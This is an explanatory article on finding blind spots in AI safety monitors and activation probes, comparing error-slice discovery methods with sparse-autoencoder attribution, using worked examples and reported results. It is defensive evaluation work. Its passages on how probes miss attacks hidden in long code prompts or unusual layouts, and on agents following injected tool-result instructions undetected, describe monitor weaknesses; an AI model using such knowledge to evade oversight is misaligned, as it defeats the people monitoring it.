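# Finding the blind spots of AI monitors: error-slice discovery and interpretability features compared

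## What a blind spot is and why average scores hide it

In AI safety, a monitor is a classifier that runs alongside a language model and flags inputs, outputs or internal states that meet some safety criterion. It might flag a request for help with a cyberattack or a message from a user in danger. Companies that serve language models to the public use monitors because models trained to refuse harmful requests still comply with some. They usually judge a monitor by one or two scores averaged over a large test set. A monitor can score well on average and still have a blind spot, which is a recognisable kind of input that it mostly misses.

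Developers can look for blind spots with two families of tools. Slice discovery methods take a classifier's errors on a labelled dataset and search for groups of similar inputs where errors are concentrated. Error attribution uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks a language model's internal state into a few components drawn from a very large set. A developer then checks which components correlate with the errors. Slice discovery came out of work on image classifiers, while SAEs came out of research on the internal workings of language models.

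### Monitors and probes

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two monitor designs. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor, or probe, is a much smaller classifier that reads the first model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes to produce each word. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes built to flag conversations where a bad answer could do real harm matched the performance of medium-sized language-model monitors with roughly a millionth of the computation. By October 2026, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) described probes as a standard tool for real-time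 monitoring.

The simplest probe is linear. At a chosen layer of the language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) has an activation vector h with some thousands of coordinates. The probe computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w holds one weight per coordinate, w·h means "multiply coordinate by coordinate and add up", and b is a constant. Training picks w and b so that the labelled examples that call for a flag get high scores and the others low ones. The developer then sets a threshold, and the monitor flags any input whose score exceeds it.

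A message has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for turning many activations into one score. Wu and Wei's linear probe uses only the last token. Others average over all tokens or take the highest token score. Alfano and colleagues built a more elaborate probe that has about 350,000 parameters and carries a memory from token to token, though its last step is still a weighted sum plus a constant.

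### The usual measures

A monitor can go wrong in two ways. It can miss an input it should flag, or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. Raising the threshold buys fewer false alarms at the price of more misses. A handful of measures recur in the literature:

- Recall is the share of truly dangerous inputs that the monitor flags. The miss rate is one minus recall.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags.
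- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn dangerous input scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, counting ties as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.
- A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples.
- A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance were at work.

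AUROC is the most popular headline figure but probably the least useful to somebody running a monitor. It averages over all possible pairs of dangerous and harmless inputs without setting a threshold, while an operator must choose one and can tolerate few false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a test of AI agents that encounter malicious instructions in tool results. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.922 across individual runs, but at the threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm limit, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the malicious instruction. In a less extreme case, McKenzie and colleagues' preferred type of probe averaged above 0.95 AUROC on the development datasets, but their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases on the test datasets at a 1% false-positive rate.

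Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is therefore a better metric, but it still averages over every kind of dangerous input in the test set.

### A monitor that misses support tickets

Suppose a company runs a monitor that flags messages from users in danger. Its test set contains 1,000 such messages, and the monitor misses 50 of them, so its recall is 95%. Forty of the 1,000 are formatted as support-ticket forms, with fields for category, priority and description, and the request for help is in the description field.

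| Messages from users in danger | Number | Missed | Miss rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-ticket forms | 40 | 28 | 70% | 30% |
| All others | 960 | 22 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 95% |

The forms are 4% of the dangerous messages, so they can move overall recall by only four points, from 93.8% if the monitor misses every form to 97.8% if it catches them all. AUROC hides a failure on the forms in the same way. If the monitor ranked the forms against harmless messages no better than chance, and ranked all other dangerous messages with an AUROC of 0.99, the overall AUROC would still be 0.97.

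Forty messages is a small sample, but the gap here is large enough to be clear. The 95% interval for the miss rate on forms is about 55% to 82% (by the Wilson method, which suits small counts), compared with 1.5% to 3.4% for the rest. For a group named in advance, the p-value of such a gap is far below one in a billion. A smaller gap or a smaller group would leave real doubt. Even finding no errors doesn't rule out a small error rate. Alfano and colleagues note that zero flags in 3,217 harmless coding sessions is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.12%.

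The numbers in this example are invented, but real monitors can show the same pattern. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of probes for cyberattack requests at Google DeepMind. A linear probe that averages over all tokens had an overall test error of 6.18%, but it missed 13.69% of short attack prompts and 99.13% of the attacks that the team had buried in very long prompts full of computer code. The overall error hides this failure partly because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. That weighting is sensible for a service where nearly all traffic is harmless, but it means that missing almost every attack of one kind may raise the overall error only slightly. A second probe, which weights tokens by learned importance, had a lower overall error of 3.53% but still missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

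Data source can matter as much as length. At its stricter threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions overall. It caught 92.1% of the harmful sessions from their synthetic attack campaign but 72.7% of those from deployment data, which are presumably closer to what the monitor will process in use.

In both cases the researchers knew which groups to tabulate because the dataset recorded where each prompt came from. The company's dataset did not record "support-ticket form", so the developer would first have to suspect that this form mattered, or have a tool that suggests it.

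### What counts as an error slice

A slice is a group of inputs that share some attribute, and an error slice is one where the classifier does markedly worse than elsewhere. The usual formal statement comes from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, which introduced a slice discovery method of the same name. Write g for the classifier, X for an input, Y for its correct label, and S for membership of the group (1 if the input belongs, 0 if not). Let ℓ be a measure of performance, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The classifier has degraded performance on the group if

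E[ℓ(g(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(g(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε

In words, expected performance is lower inside the group than outside it by more than a margin ε. The margin depends on the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10 percentage points of accuracy when they built their tests.

Among messages from users in danger, every error is a miss. Accuracy on these messages is 30% for forms and 97.7% for the rest, so forms count as an error slice for any margin under 67.7 points. An error slice whose errors are misses is a blind spot. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the group with the whole class, including the group itself, which gives a gap of 65 points. The choice makes little difference for a group this small, but it would halve the gap for a group that made up half the class.

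The inequality alone is too easy to satisfy. A group made up of the 50 missed messages has zero accuracy, and so does any random sample of errors. A slice must therefore also be coherent, meaning that its members share a property a person can recognise and describe. In a user study, Johnson and colleagues showed some participants random misclassified images as a baseline, and observed that such a sample is high in error but unlikely to be coherent.

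A slice needs to be coherent so that people can recognise its members before the monitor scores them. A message joins the pile of 50 only once someone knows that the monitor got it wrong, so the pile gives no guidance about the next message. Anyone can recognise a support-ticket form in advance, so the company can collect more forms, add them to the training data, or send every form to a second check. A coherent slice also includes messages that the monitor got right. Here the slice is all 40 forms, including the 12 that the monitor caught, and a tool that returned only the 28 misses would overstate the monitor's error rate on forms. A useful slice must also have a high error rate. Messages sent on a Tuesday are easy to describe as a group, but the monitor probably does no worse on them than on other messages.

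Blind spots often come from a shortcut in the training data. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite classifiers for collapsed lungs that had learned to rely on the chest drain visible in many of the X-rays. Drains are used to treat the condition, so the classifiers tended to fail on patients who had not been treated yet, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

### Embeddings and sparse autoencoders

A program needs a measure of similarity to group similar inputs, and embeddings provide one. An embedding model turns each input into a vector, and inputs that people would consider alike tend to get vectors that lie close together. Some embedding models place images and text in the same space, so a photo of a snowy road lies near the words "snowy road". Slice discovery methods look for regions of the space with too many errors, mostly by some form of clustering.

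How easy the blind spot is to find depends on which features the embedding captures. An embedding that reflects layout places the 40 forms close together, so the cluster of misses is easy to spot. If the embedding reflects only topic, each form sits among other messages on its subject, such as domestic violence or overdoses, and the misses are scattered across regions where the monitor mostly does well.

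An SAE works on the language model's activations and takes each one apart. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the standard form in releasing a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. In the notation used here:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation h into a much longer list f of the SAE's latent activations. The function σ sets most of these to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, given by a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its entry in f and adds the results to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have between about 16,000 and a million latents, and the training target is between 10 and 150 active at a time.

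Training minimises the reconstruction error, the squared distance between h and ĥ, plus a penalty on the number of active latents. By allowing only a few latents to be active, the penalty is meant to make each one represent something nameable, such as legal language or the field headings of a form, but this is not guaranteed. Latents also come without names, so a person or, more often, another language model has to label each one after examining the inputs that activate it.

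An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and even a small error can matter to a probe. Squared error measures the distance between the reconstruction and the original. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this does not directly measure whether a given property can still be predicted from the reconstruction. If the missing part lies along the probe's weight vector w, the SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still lose much of the information the probe uses.

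### Where it fails, and what makes it fail

A developer who suspects a blind spot wants to know where the monitor fails and what in the input makes it fail. Slice discovery addresses the first question, ideally by identifying a category such as "support-ticket forms". Error attribution aims to answer the second. For example, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) approximates a linear probe's score as a sum of contributions from individual latents, so a developer can look for latents that lower the score on missed messages.

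A correct answer to one question may not answer the other. The monitor may miss support-ticket forms because the field headings resemble routine customer service, because people write tersely in a small box, or because averaging over all tokens lets boilerplate outweigh two sentences that express fear. "Support-ticket forms" correctly answers the first question in all three cases, but each case needs a different repair. Conversely, a latent for field headings might lower the score on every form, including those the monitor catches comfortably, in which case the developer could not locate the misses from the latent alone.

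Both tools need labelled data that was not used to train the monitor. An SAE can be trained on activations without labels, but we need labels to know that an unflagged message was a miss. Keeping the data separate is a good idea because a classifier usually does better on its training examples than it will in use. Johnson and colleagues, following earlier work, ran their slice discovery algorithms on a held-out set.

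The data must also contain enough of the failures. With 100 messages from users in danger instead of 1,000, the company could expect 4 forms, about 3 of them missed, and 2 unrelated misses. That is probably too few for any method to learn much from. Labelling can remove failures too. Alfano and colleagues had a language model label each stretch of a session. When its lines of reasoning led to different verdicts, they left the stretch unlabelled and excluded it from the evaluation, so any errors the probe makes on these borderline stretches are not counted.

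Neither tool can find a failure that is absent from the data it searches. Kramár and colleagues included long attack prompts in their test set but not in their training or validation data. A developer who searched the validation errors with either tool would have missed a failure that affected 99% of such attacks.

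## How slice discovery groups a monitor's errors

Most slice discovery methods for images and text follow the same recipe:

1. Represent each input as a vector, which can come from the classifier itself or from a separate embedding model.
2. Optionally, compress the vectors to fewer dimensions, where clusters are usually easier to find.
3. Group the inputs with the errors in view. Clustering on the vectors alone returns topics and formats whether or not the classifier has trouble with them.
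4. Rank the groups, so that a developer starts with the one most likely to matter.
5. Describe each group, either by reading its members or by having a program propose a phrase.

The methods differ most in the third step. Giving errors too little weight produces coherent groups on which the classifier does about as well as it does elsewhere, while giving them too much weight groups unrelated mistakes together.

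### Domino and Spotlight

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, assumes that every input belongs to one of several hidden slices. Each slice has a centre and a spread in embedding space (a Gaussian, or bell curve in many dimensions), a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. Domino looks for the slices that make the observed data most probable, which means maximising

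Σ_i log Σ_j P(slice j) · P(z_i | slice j) · P(y_i | slice j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | slice j)^γ

where z_i is the embedding of input i, y_i its correct label and ŷ_i the classifier's prediction. The fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It computes how probable it is that each input belongs to each slice, then re-estimates the slices from those probabilities, and repeats until little changes.

The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Suppose a missed message could belong to slice A, where the monitor misses 90% of messages, or to an equally large slice B, where it misses 10%. The message's embedding fits B four times as well as A. At γ = 0, errors have no influence, and the message has a 20% probability of belonging to A. At γ = 1, the odds for A are 1/4 × 9, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 69%. At γ = 2, the probability is 95%. With a very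 large γ, Domino would sort messages into missed and caught, regardless of what they were about.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. It then searches thousands of candidate phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result. For the support-ticket forms, the subtraction should remove "person in danger", which all the dangerous messages share, and leave something closer to "support ticket". The phrases and the inputs must share an embedding space, and any ordinary text embedding model provides one for a text monitor.

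Domino's mixture model took its inspiration from an earlier method by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*. Spotlight doesn't divide up the whole dataset. It searches for one region of the embedding space where the average loss is high. The loss e_i is a number for how wrong the classifier is on input i, in the simplest case 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. A spotlight with centre μ and radius r gives each input the weight

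k_i = max(1 − ‖z_i − μ‖² / r², 0)

so an input at the centre has weight 1 and anything outside the radius has weight 0. The algorithm chooses μ and r to maximise the weighted average loss, Σ k_i e_i / Σ k_i, on condition that the total weight Σ k_i is at least some minimum S. Without the minimum, the spotlight could shrink to a single error. The search begins with a spotlight over the whole dataset and gradually tightens it. To find further regions, the algorithm reduces each loss in proportion to the weight the input has just received and searches again.

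One test in d'Eon and colleagues' paper is close to the situation of a text monitor. They ran Spotlight on 20,000 Amazon reviews, using a small language model trained on English sentences to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The first spotlight brought up reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classed as negative. In contrast, almost all the individual reviews with the highest losses had wrong labels, such as a scathing review with a four-star rating. Someone who only read the worst errors one by one would have learned about the labelling mistakes but probably not about the model's problem with Spanish.

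### Spotlight by hand on twelve messages

For example, a monitor might check twelve messages from users in danger, four written as support-ticket forms and eight in plain prose. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, layout and topic. Layout runs from 1 for plain prose to 10 for a form, and topic is 1 for domestic violence, 2 for stalking and 3 for an overdose. The monitor misses three of the forms and one of the prose messages, so its average loss over all twelve is 4/12, or 0.33.

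| Message | Layout | Topic | Monitor | Weight if S = 2 | Weight if S = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 8 | 2 | missed | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Form B | 10 | 2 | missed | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Form C | 9 | 3 | missed | 1 | 1 |
| Form D | 9 | 1 | caught | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prose E | 1 | 1 | missed | 0 | 0 |
| Seven other prose messages | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | caught | 0 | 0 |

The seven caught prose messages lie at (2, 1), (3, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 3).

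In this example, the minimum total weight S is 2 and the spotlight is centred on form C with r = 2. Form C gets weight 1. Forms A and B are at a squared distance of 2, so each gets 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Form D is at a squared distance of 4, exactly on the edge, so it gets 0. The total weight is 2, which meets the minimum. The average loss is 1, and no spotlight can have a higher one.

If S is raised to 3, the three missed forms can't supply enough weight alone, because only one of them can sit at the centre. The spotlight must also include something the monitor caught. The best solution keeps the same centre and widens r² to 8, which gives an average loss of (0.75 + 0.75 + 1) / 3 = 0.83.

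Both searches lead to the forms, but both exaggerate how often the monitor misses them. The monitor misses 75% of the forms, while the spotlights have average losses of 100% and 83%, because the search moves the centre away from the form that the monitor caught. Measuring the error rate requires counting hits and misses over all the forms.

For a second spotlight with S = 3, the loss of form C drops to 0 and the losses of A and B drop to 0.25, while prose message E keeps its loss of 1. A spotlight on E must place at least two thirds of its weight on neighbours the monitor caught, so its average loss can't exceed 0.33, the rate for the whole set. E is an isolated miss and isn't evidence of a second slice.

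Without the layout coordinate, only topic remains, and the best spotlight covers the four messages about stalking. The monitor missed the two written as forms and caught the two written in prose, for an average loss of 0.5. A developer who read those four would probably conclude that the monitor is weak on stalking.

### PlaneSpot, InfEmbed and a neighbour graph

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, noticed that few methods made much use of the second step of the recipe, and designed PlaneSpot around it. PlaneSpot works on one class at a time. In the support-ticket example, that class would be the 1,000 messages the monitor should flag. PlaneSpot compresses the classifier's last-layer vectors to two coordinates with scvis, then adds a third, the classifier's confidence multiplied by an adjustable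 weight. Two messages that overlap on the first two coordinates can therefore still end up in different clusters if the monitor's confidence in them differs.

PlaneSpot fits a Gaussian mixture to these three coordinates. It chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra cluster. It then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. If the 40 forms made up one cluster, it would score 0.7 × 28 = 19.6. The other 960 messages, with 22 misses, would score 0.5 as a single cluster. A cluster of three odd messages that the monitor missed would score 3, so it would rank below the forms despite its 100% error rate.

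Closeness in an embedding is only a stand-in for what a developer cares about, which is whether errors have the same cause. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, define coherence that way: the errors in a slice should be "wrong for the same reason". Their method, InfEmbed, takes the reason to be the training data. It relies on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if the developer removed one training example and retrained. The influence of training example t on test example i is

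I(t, i) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Two test examples belong together if the same training examples help or harm them. Comparing them across the whole training set would be unwieldy, so InfEmbed computes a short vector for each example such that the dot product of two vectors approximates the influence. It then clusters the test examples with K-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves every centre to the average of its members, and repeats.

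For a linear classifier the comparison reduces to something simple, and it applies directly to a linear probe. Let p be the probability the probe assigns to "flag", y the correct label (1 or 0) and h the activation vector. Leaving aside the scaling by H, the similarity of two messages is proportional to

(y − p)(y′ − p′) · (h · h′)

The first factor is large when the probe makes the same kind of confident error on both messages, and the second measures how similar their activations are. For the first factor, two missed messages with p = 0.1 give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one such miss and a correct detection with p = 0.9 give 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A miss and a false alarm with p = 0.9 give −0.81, so InfEmbed tends to keep them apart even if the texts look similar. InfEmbed therefore takes errors into account without a parameter like Domino's γ, which Wang and colleagues describe as hard to tune.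 Most of the computation goes into H, but this should be manageable for a linear probe, which has only a few thousand parameters. The developer also needs the probe's training data.

K-means still requires the user to choose K, the number of slices, which few people know in advance. A variant called InfEmbed-Rule takes a more natural instruction, such as "accuracy below 60% and more than 25 members", and keeps splitting clusters until it finds some that meet these criteria or the clusters become too small.

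A more recent method, from *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), includes coherence in its objective. It links each input to its nearest neighbours in the embedding, then searches for a set of limited size that maximises total loss plus a multiple of the number of links inside the set. A scattered set of errors scores badly because it has few internal links. The method uses losses instead of class predictions, so it also works for models that aren't classifiers. Yu and colleagues tried it on chest X-rays, driving scenes and toxic comments.

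### Naming the attributes first

All of these methods find a group first and must then describe it. A second set of methods searches combinations of named attributes, so every slice already has a description.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built Slice Finder for tables, where each row already has named columns. They object to clusters because similar examples can still differ on many features, which makes a cluster hard to sum up. In Slice Finder, a slice is a combination of conditions such as "country = Germany and gender = male". The program compares the average loss inside the slice, m_S, with the average over everything else, m_R, through an effect size:

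√2 · (m_S − m_R) / √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

The σ² terms are the variances of the losses. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.8 is large and 1.3 is very large. The support-ticket forms, with a 70% miss rate compared with 2.3%, have an effect size of about 2.0. Slice Finder also tests each candidate that passes for statistical significance, correcting for the number of tests.

The search starts with single conditions and adds one at a time. Once a slice qualifies, Slice Finder reports it and doesn't refine it further, which keeps the descriptions short. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, point out that this can hide the slices with the largest errors. If the monitor did moderately badly on messages sent through the help desk, Slice Finder would report that slice and never report "sent through the help desk and formatted as a form", even if nearly all of the misses were in that smaller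 slice.

SliceLine instead gives every slice a score and finds the K highest. For a slice S in a dataset of n examples, the score is

α · (error rate in S / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) · (n / |S| − 1)

The first part of the score rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. Checking every combination of attributes would take too long, so SliceLine relies on the fact that adding a condition can only shrink a slice and reduce its total error. It uses this to calculate the best score that any refinement of a slice could reach, and skips the whole branch if that score is too low. The search is still exact, meaning that no combination of the given attributes can score higher than the ones it returns.

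The choice of α matters a lot for rare blind spots. The forms have 14 times the overall miss rate but make up only one twenty-fifth of the messages, which gives them a score of 13α − 24(1 − α). SliceLine returns only slices with positive scores, so a company has to set α above about 0.65 to find the forms. At 0.5, the default in the published algorithm, SliceLine returns no slices, because a slice with a positive score would have to contain more errors than the whole dataset.

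Messages and images don't come with columns of attributes, so *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a large multimodal model to create them. The model suggests attributes that might cause errors, working from a description of the task and from comparisons between pairs of images. It then sets a fixed list of possible values for each attribute and tags every image. HiBug2 searches combinations of these values much as SliceLine does, dropping any with fewer than ten members and any on which the classifier does better than on the broader slice they came from. For a text monitor, the attributes might be language, length, format, tone and whether the request comes at the start or the end.

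Such a search can return far more slices than there are problems. HiBug2 found 1,086 error slices for one image classifier, on 4,250 pictures of five kinds of bear. To see whether these were separate faults, Chen and colleagues repaired one slice, white sitting teddy bears, by training the classifier further on 20 additional matching images.

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
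| In the repaired slice | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| In slices that share a tag with it | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| In slices that share no tag with it | 82.9% | 79.1% |

Slices that shared one of the two tags improved slightly, so at least some of the 1,086 slices seem to reflect the same weakness. Performance elsewhere fell by more than that gain, probably because training for 20 epochs on 20 images overfitted the classifier to them. This was one repair of one slice, and the 2-point improvement could easily be noise. Still, it makes sense for a developer to fix the worst slice and run the search again before working through the rest of the list.

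*CB-SLICE* (2026) combines named attributes with clustering for classifiers that predict named concepts before they give an answer. It groups their mistakes at the concept level, again with a Gaussian mixture, so the members of a slice share both the true concepts and the wrong ones.

### Starting from hypotheses

Combinations of tags can't express every kind of failure. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a bicycle partly hidden by a person and a dumpster that looks like a truck. The tags "bicycle" and "hidden" leave out what is hiding the bicycle, and no simple tag captures the dumpster's resemblance to a truck. A monitor's failures could well depend on similar relations between parts of a message. For example, a monitor might miss a request for help that appears in the description field, below fields that make it look routine.

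GH-ESD therefore works with hypotheses in full sentences. A language model proposes some from general knowledge of what makes the task hard. Others come from the data: a vision-language model describes a sample of image regions, and a language model turns recurring features into candidate conditions. The vision-language model then has to say whether each object in the dataset fits each hypothesis. GH-ESD doesn't take the bare answer. It reads the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", a and b, and computes

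match = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

which lies between 0 and 1.

GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as the match gets stronger. It excludes objects with a match of 0.5 or less, sorts the rest, slides a window along them and fits a line in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. Requiring a trend is a sensible guard against a vision-language model that outputs "yes" too often, since spurious matches shouldn't produce a steady rise in errors. But a window can hold as few as five objects, and the steepest of many short lines may be steep by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation, which seems safer for a small set of missed messages.

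GH-ESD returned 102 slices on the benchmark its authors built, while HiBug2 returned 3,666. The shorter list is much easier to read. But neither source of hypotheses is sure to be complete, and GH-ESD can't report a failure that no human or machine has put into words, whereas a clustering method can return a group that nobody had thought of.

### What changes for text monitors and probes

Most of this work is on images. Applying it to monitors raises three problems: where to get the vectors, how to turn a long conversation into one vector, and how to work with few misses.

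**Choosing the vectors.** Spotlight and PlaneSpot use the classifier's own last layer, while Domino uses an outside embedding. When Eyuboglu and colleagues compared the two on trained image classifiers, the share of the top ten returned images that belonged to the planted slice was nearly 15 percentage points higher with outside embeddings. The gap was much smaller where the classifier had learned a shortcut. For example, a classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them, so its activations separate X-rays with a visible drain from those without one. A classifier that does badly on a rare subgroup may never have learned to distinguish it, in which case its activations mix the subgroup with everything else. d'Eon and colleagues also warn that a biased representation could cause Spotlight to miss an important failure.

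The result may not carry over fully to probes. An image classifier learns its last layer for its task and can discard whatever the task doesn't need. A probe reads activations from a language model trained to predict text, and these probably carry layout, language and tone whether or not the probe uses them. A linear probe's score depends on a single direction, w, so two groups with similar scores may still be far apart in other directions, where a clustering method could separate them. This is a reason to expect the monitored model's activations to work better here than a classifier's last layer did for images, but the image experiments don't test it.

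If the chosen layer doesn't distinguish a plea for help in a form from routine customer service, the probe will miss the plea, and grouping by activations will scatter these misses among routine-looking messages. An outside text model doesn't share this weakness, though it may group messages mainly by topic, which is what went wrong in the twelve-message example. Running the search once with each takes little compute, and a slice that only one of them finds is still worth checking. The activations of a text monitor behind a commercial interface aren't available, so the search has to use the outside model. Domino can still be used in that case because it needs only the inputs, the labels and the monitor's predictions.

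Slice discovery has to reduce the many token vectors of a long conversation to one vector, just as a probe has to reduce them to one result. d'Eon and colleagues faced this problem with a question-answering model that gave one output per token. They used the vector of a special token meant to represent the whole text, and found little structure beyond broad subject categories. Averaging over all tokens instead can repeat the monitor's own mistake, because a 40-token request in a 20,000-token prompt contributes only 0.2% of the average. Google DeepMind's averaging probe missed almost every attack buried in a long prompt, and a search over averaged activations might find only long prompts full of code, most of them harmless.

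*VISLIX* (2025), an object-detection tool, offers a partial remedy. It also averages, but over small regions. It makes one vector for the detected object and another for an enlarged window around it, then joins the two. For conversations, a developer could join a vector for the harmful passage to one for the whole exchange, but this requires labels that mark the harmful passage. The monitor's highest-scoring passage is a poor substitute for these labels, because in a conversation the monitor missed, that passage may not be the harmful one. Recording length and position as named attributes also helps, because at least these two then don't depend on the embedding.

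The company has only 50 misses. Describing the full spread of a single Gaussian takes 8,256 numbers in the 128 dimensions to which Domino compresses its embeddings, 55 in 10 dimensions, and 6 in PlaneSpot's three. With so few misses, the company almost has to compress heavily or use a simplified spread, although compression can merge a small slice into its neighbours.

The default minimum size can also be too large for a small group of errors. d'Eon and colleagues chose a minimum spotlight of 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, because smaller spotlights were too selective to show a common theme and larger ones included too much. For 1,000 messages, 5% means a total weight of at least 50. The 40 forms can contribute at most 40, so the spotlight has to include other messages, which dilute the result.

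The results also depend on which inputs go into the search. If the test set has 100,000 harmless messages and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of them, there are 1,000 false alarms to 50 misses, and any ranking that multiplies by the number of errors will probably put false alarms at the top. Searching the dangerous messages alone, as PlaneSpot's class-by-class design does, is safer. The loss should also follow the alarm threshold, with a loss of 1 for any dangerous message that scores below it, because a message can have a fairly low training loss and still fall short of a strict threshold.

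*VISLIX* clusters only the errors. It then adds a correct detection to a slice if that detection is closer to at least one member than the members typically are to one another. The correct detections therefore can't blur the clusters, but they still count toward the slice's precision and recall.

Human judgment can make up for some of the missing data. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments, where a slice might be comments about one demographic group. Its program proposes errors that may belong together and asks an annotator to confirm which ones do. On several slices, the most effective way to choose the next question was to ask about the errors whose membership was most uncertain, which gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the membership labels. Reducing the labeling matters little to a company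 with 50 misses, since someone can read them all in an afternoon, but it could make review feasible for a monitor that produces thousands of errors a week.

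## How errors are traced to interpretable features

Once slice discovery has led the company to support-ticket forms, the developer still has to find out what in a form lowers the monitor's score. If the monitor is a linear probe and an SAE exists for the layer it reads, the developer can calculate most of the answer by replacing the activation in the probe's formula with the SAE's sum of latent directions. This gives each latent a share of the score.

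### Splitting a linear probe's score

Write e for the reconstruction error as a vector, h − ĥ. Then, exactly,

h = Σ_i f_i d_i + b_dec + e

where d_i is the direction of latent i. Putting this into the probe's score s = w·h + b gives

s = Σ_i f_i (w·d_i) + w·b_dec + b + w·e

Latent i therefore contributes f_i (w·d_i) to the probe's score, where f_i is how active the latent is on this input and w·d_i is how much the score changes per unit of activity. The terms w·b_dec and b are the same for every input, so they act as a single bias. The equation holds even if the SAE is bad, because w·e includes whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

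Suppose the monitor flags messages that score above 0, and take one form that it missed:

| Part of the score | Activation | Weight w·d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Distress" latent | 3.0 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| "Form template" latent | 6.0 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Reconstruction error | | | −0.4 |
| Bias | | | −1.0 |
| Total | | | −0.8 |

Without the template latent, the score would be +1.0 and the monitor would flag the message. The distress latent is clearly active, so the language model did represent the distress, but the form's layout outweighed it in the monitor's score.

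The +1.0 is the score after subtracting one latent's share of the activation and leaving everything else unchanged. Retyping the message as plain prose would also change other latents and the error, so the score could be different. Retyping a few missed forms and scoring both versions is an easy way to check the arithmetic.

A latent's contribution must also be compared with a baseline. If the template latent contributed −1.8 to every message, it would act as a second bias term and couldn't explain why the monitor misses forms in particular. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), an OpenAI study of why models give bad answers, measures each latent direction relative to its average over a large set of prompts. For a monitor's misses, the average over the dangerous messages it catches is probably the better baseline.

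### Pooled scores and nonlinear probes

If the probe averages over all tokens, the decomposition stays exact, with each f_i replaced by its average over the message. The developer has to run the SAE on every token and then average the latents, because the encoder is nonlinear and would give different latents if run once on the averaged activation. Averaging also dilutes a latent that is active on only a few tokens, just as it dilutes a short request in a long prompt.

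If a probe uses only the last token, a latent that is active only on field headings has a contribution of zero. But the headings may have changed the last token's activation, because the language model passes information between tokens in its earlier layers. To trace that influence, the developer has to change activations at an earlier layer and rerun the model.

Such gaps can be common. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) looked for latents that affect a model's answers in tasks such as naming a country's language. They predicted the effect of removing a latent at every token after the first in two ways, using gradients and using a regression on the latent's direction at the last token. In GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models, the gradients predicted a real effect and the regression predicted practically none in 29% to 37% of the selected cases.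 Almost all of those latents were never active at the last token. The share was only 4% in Llama 3.1 8B, but there were just 23 cases for that model.

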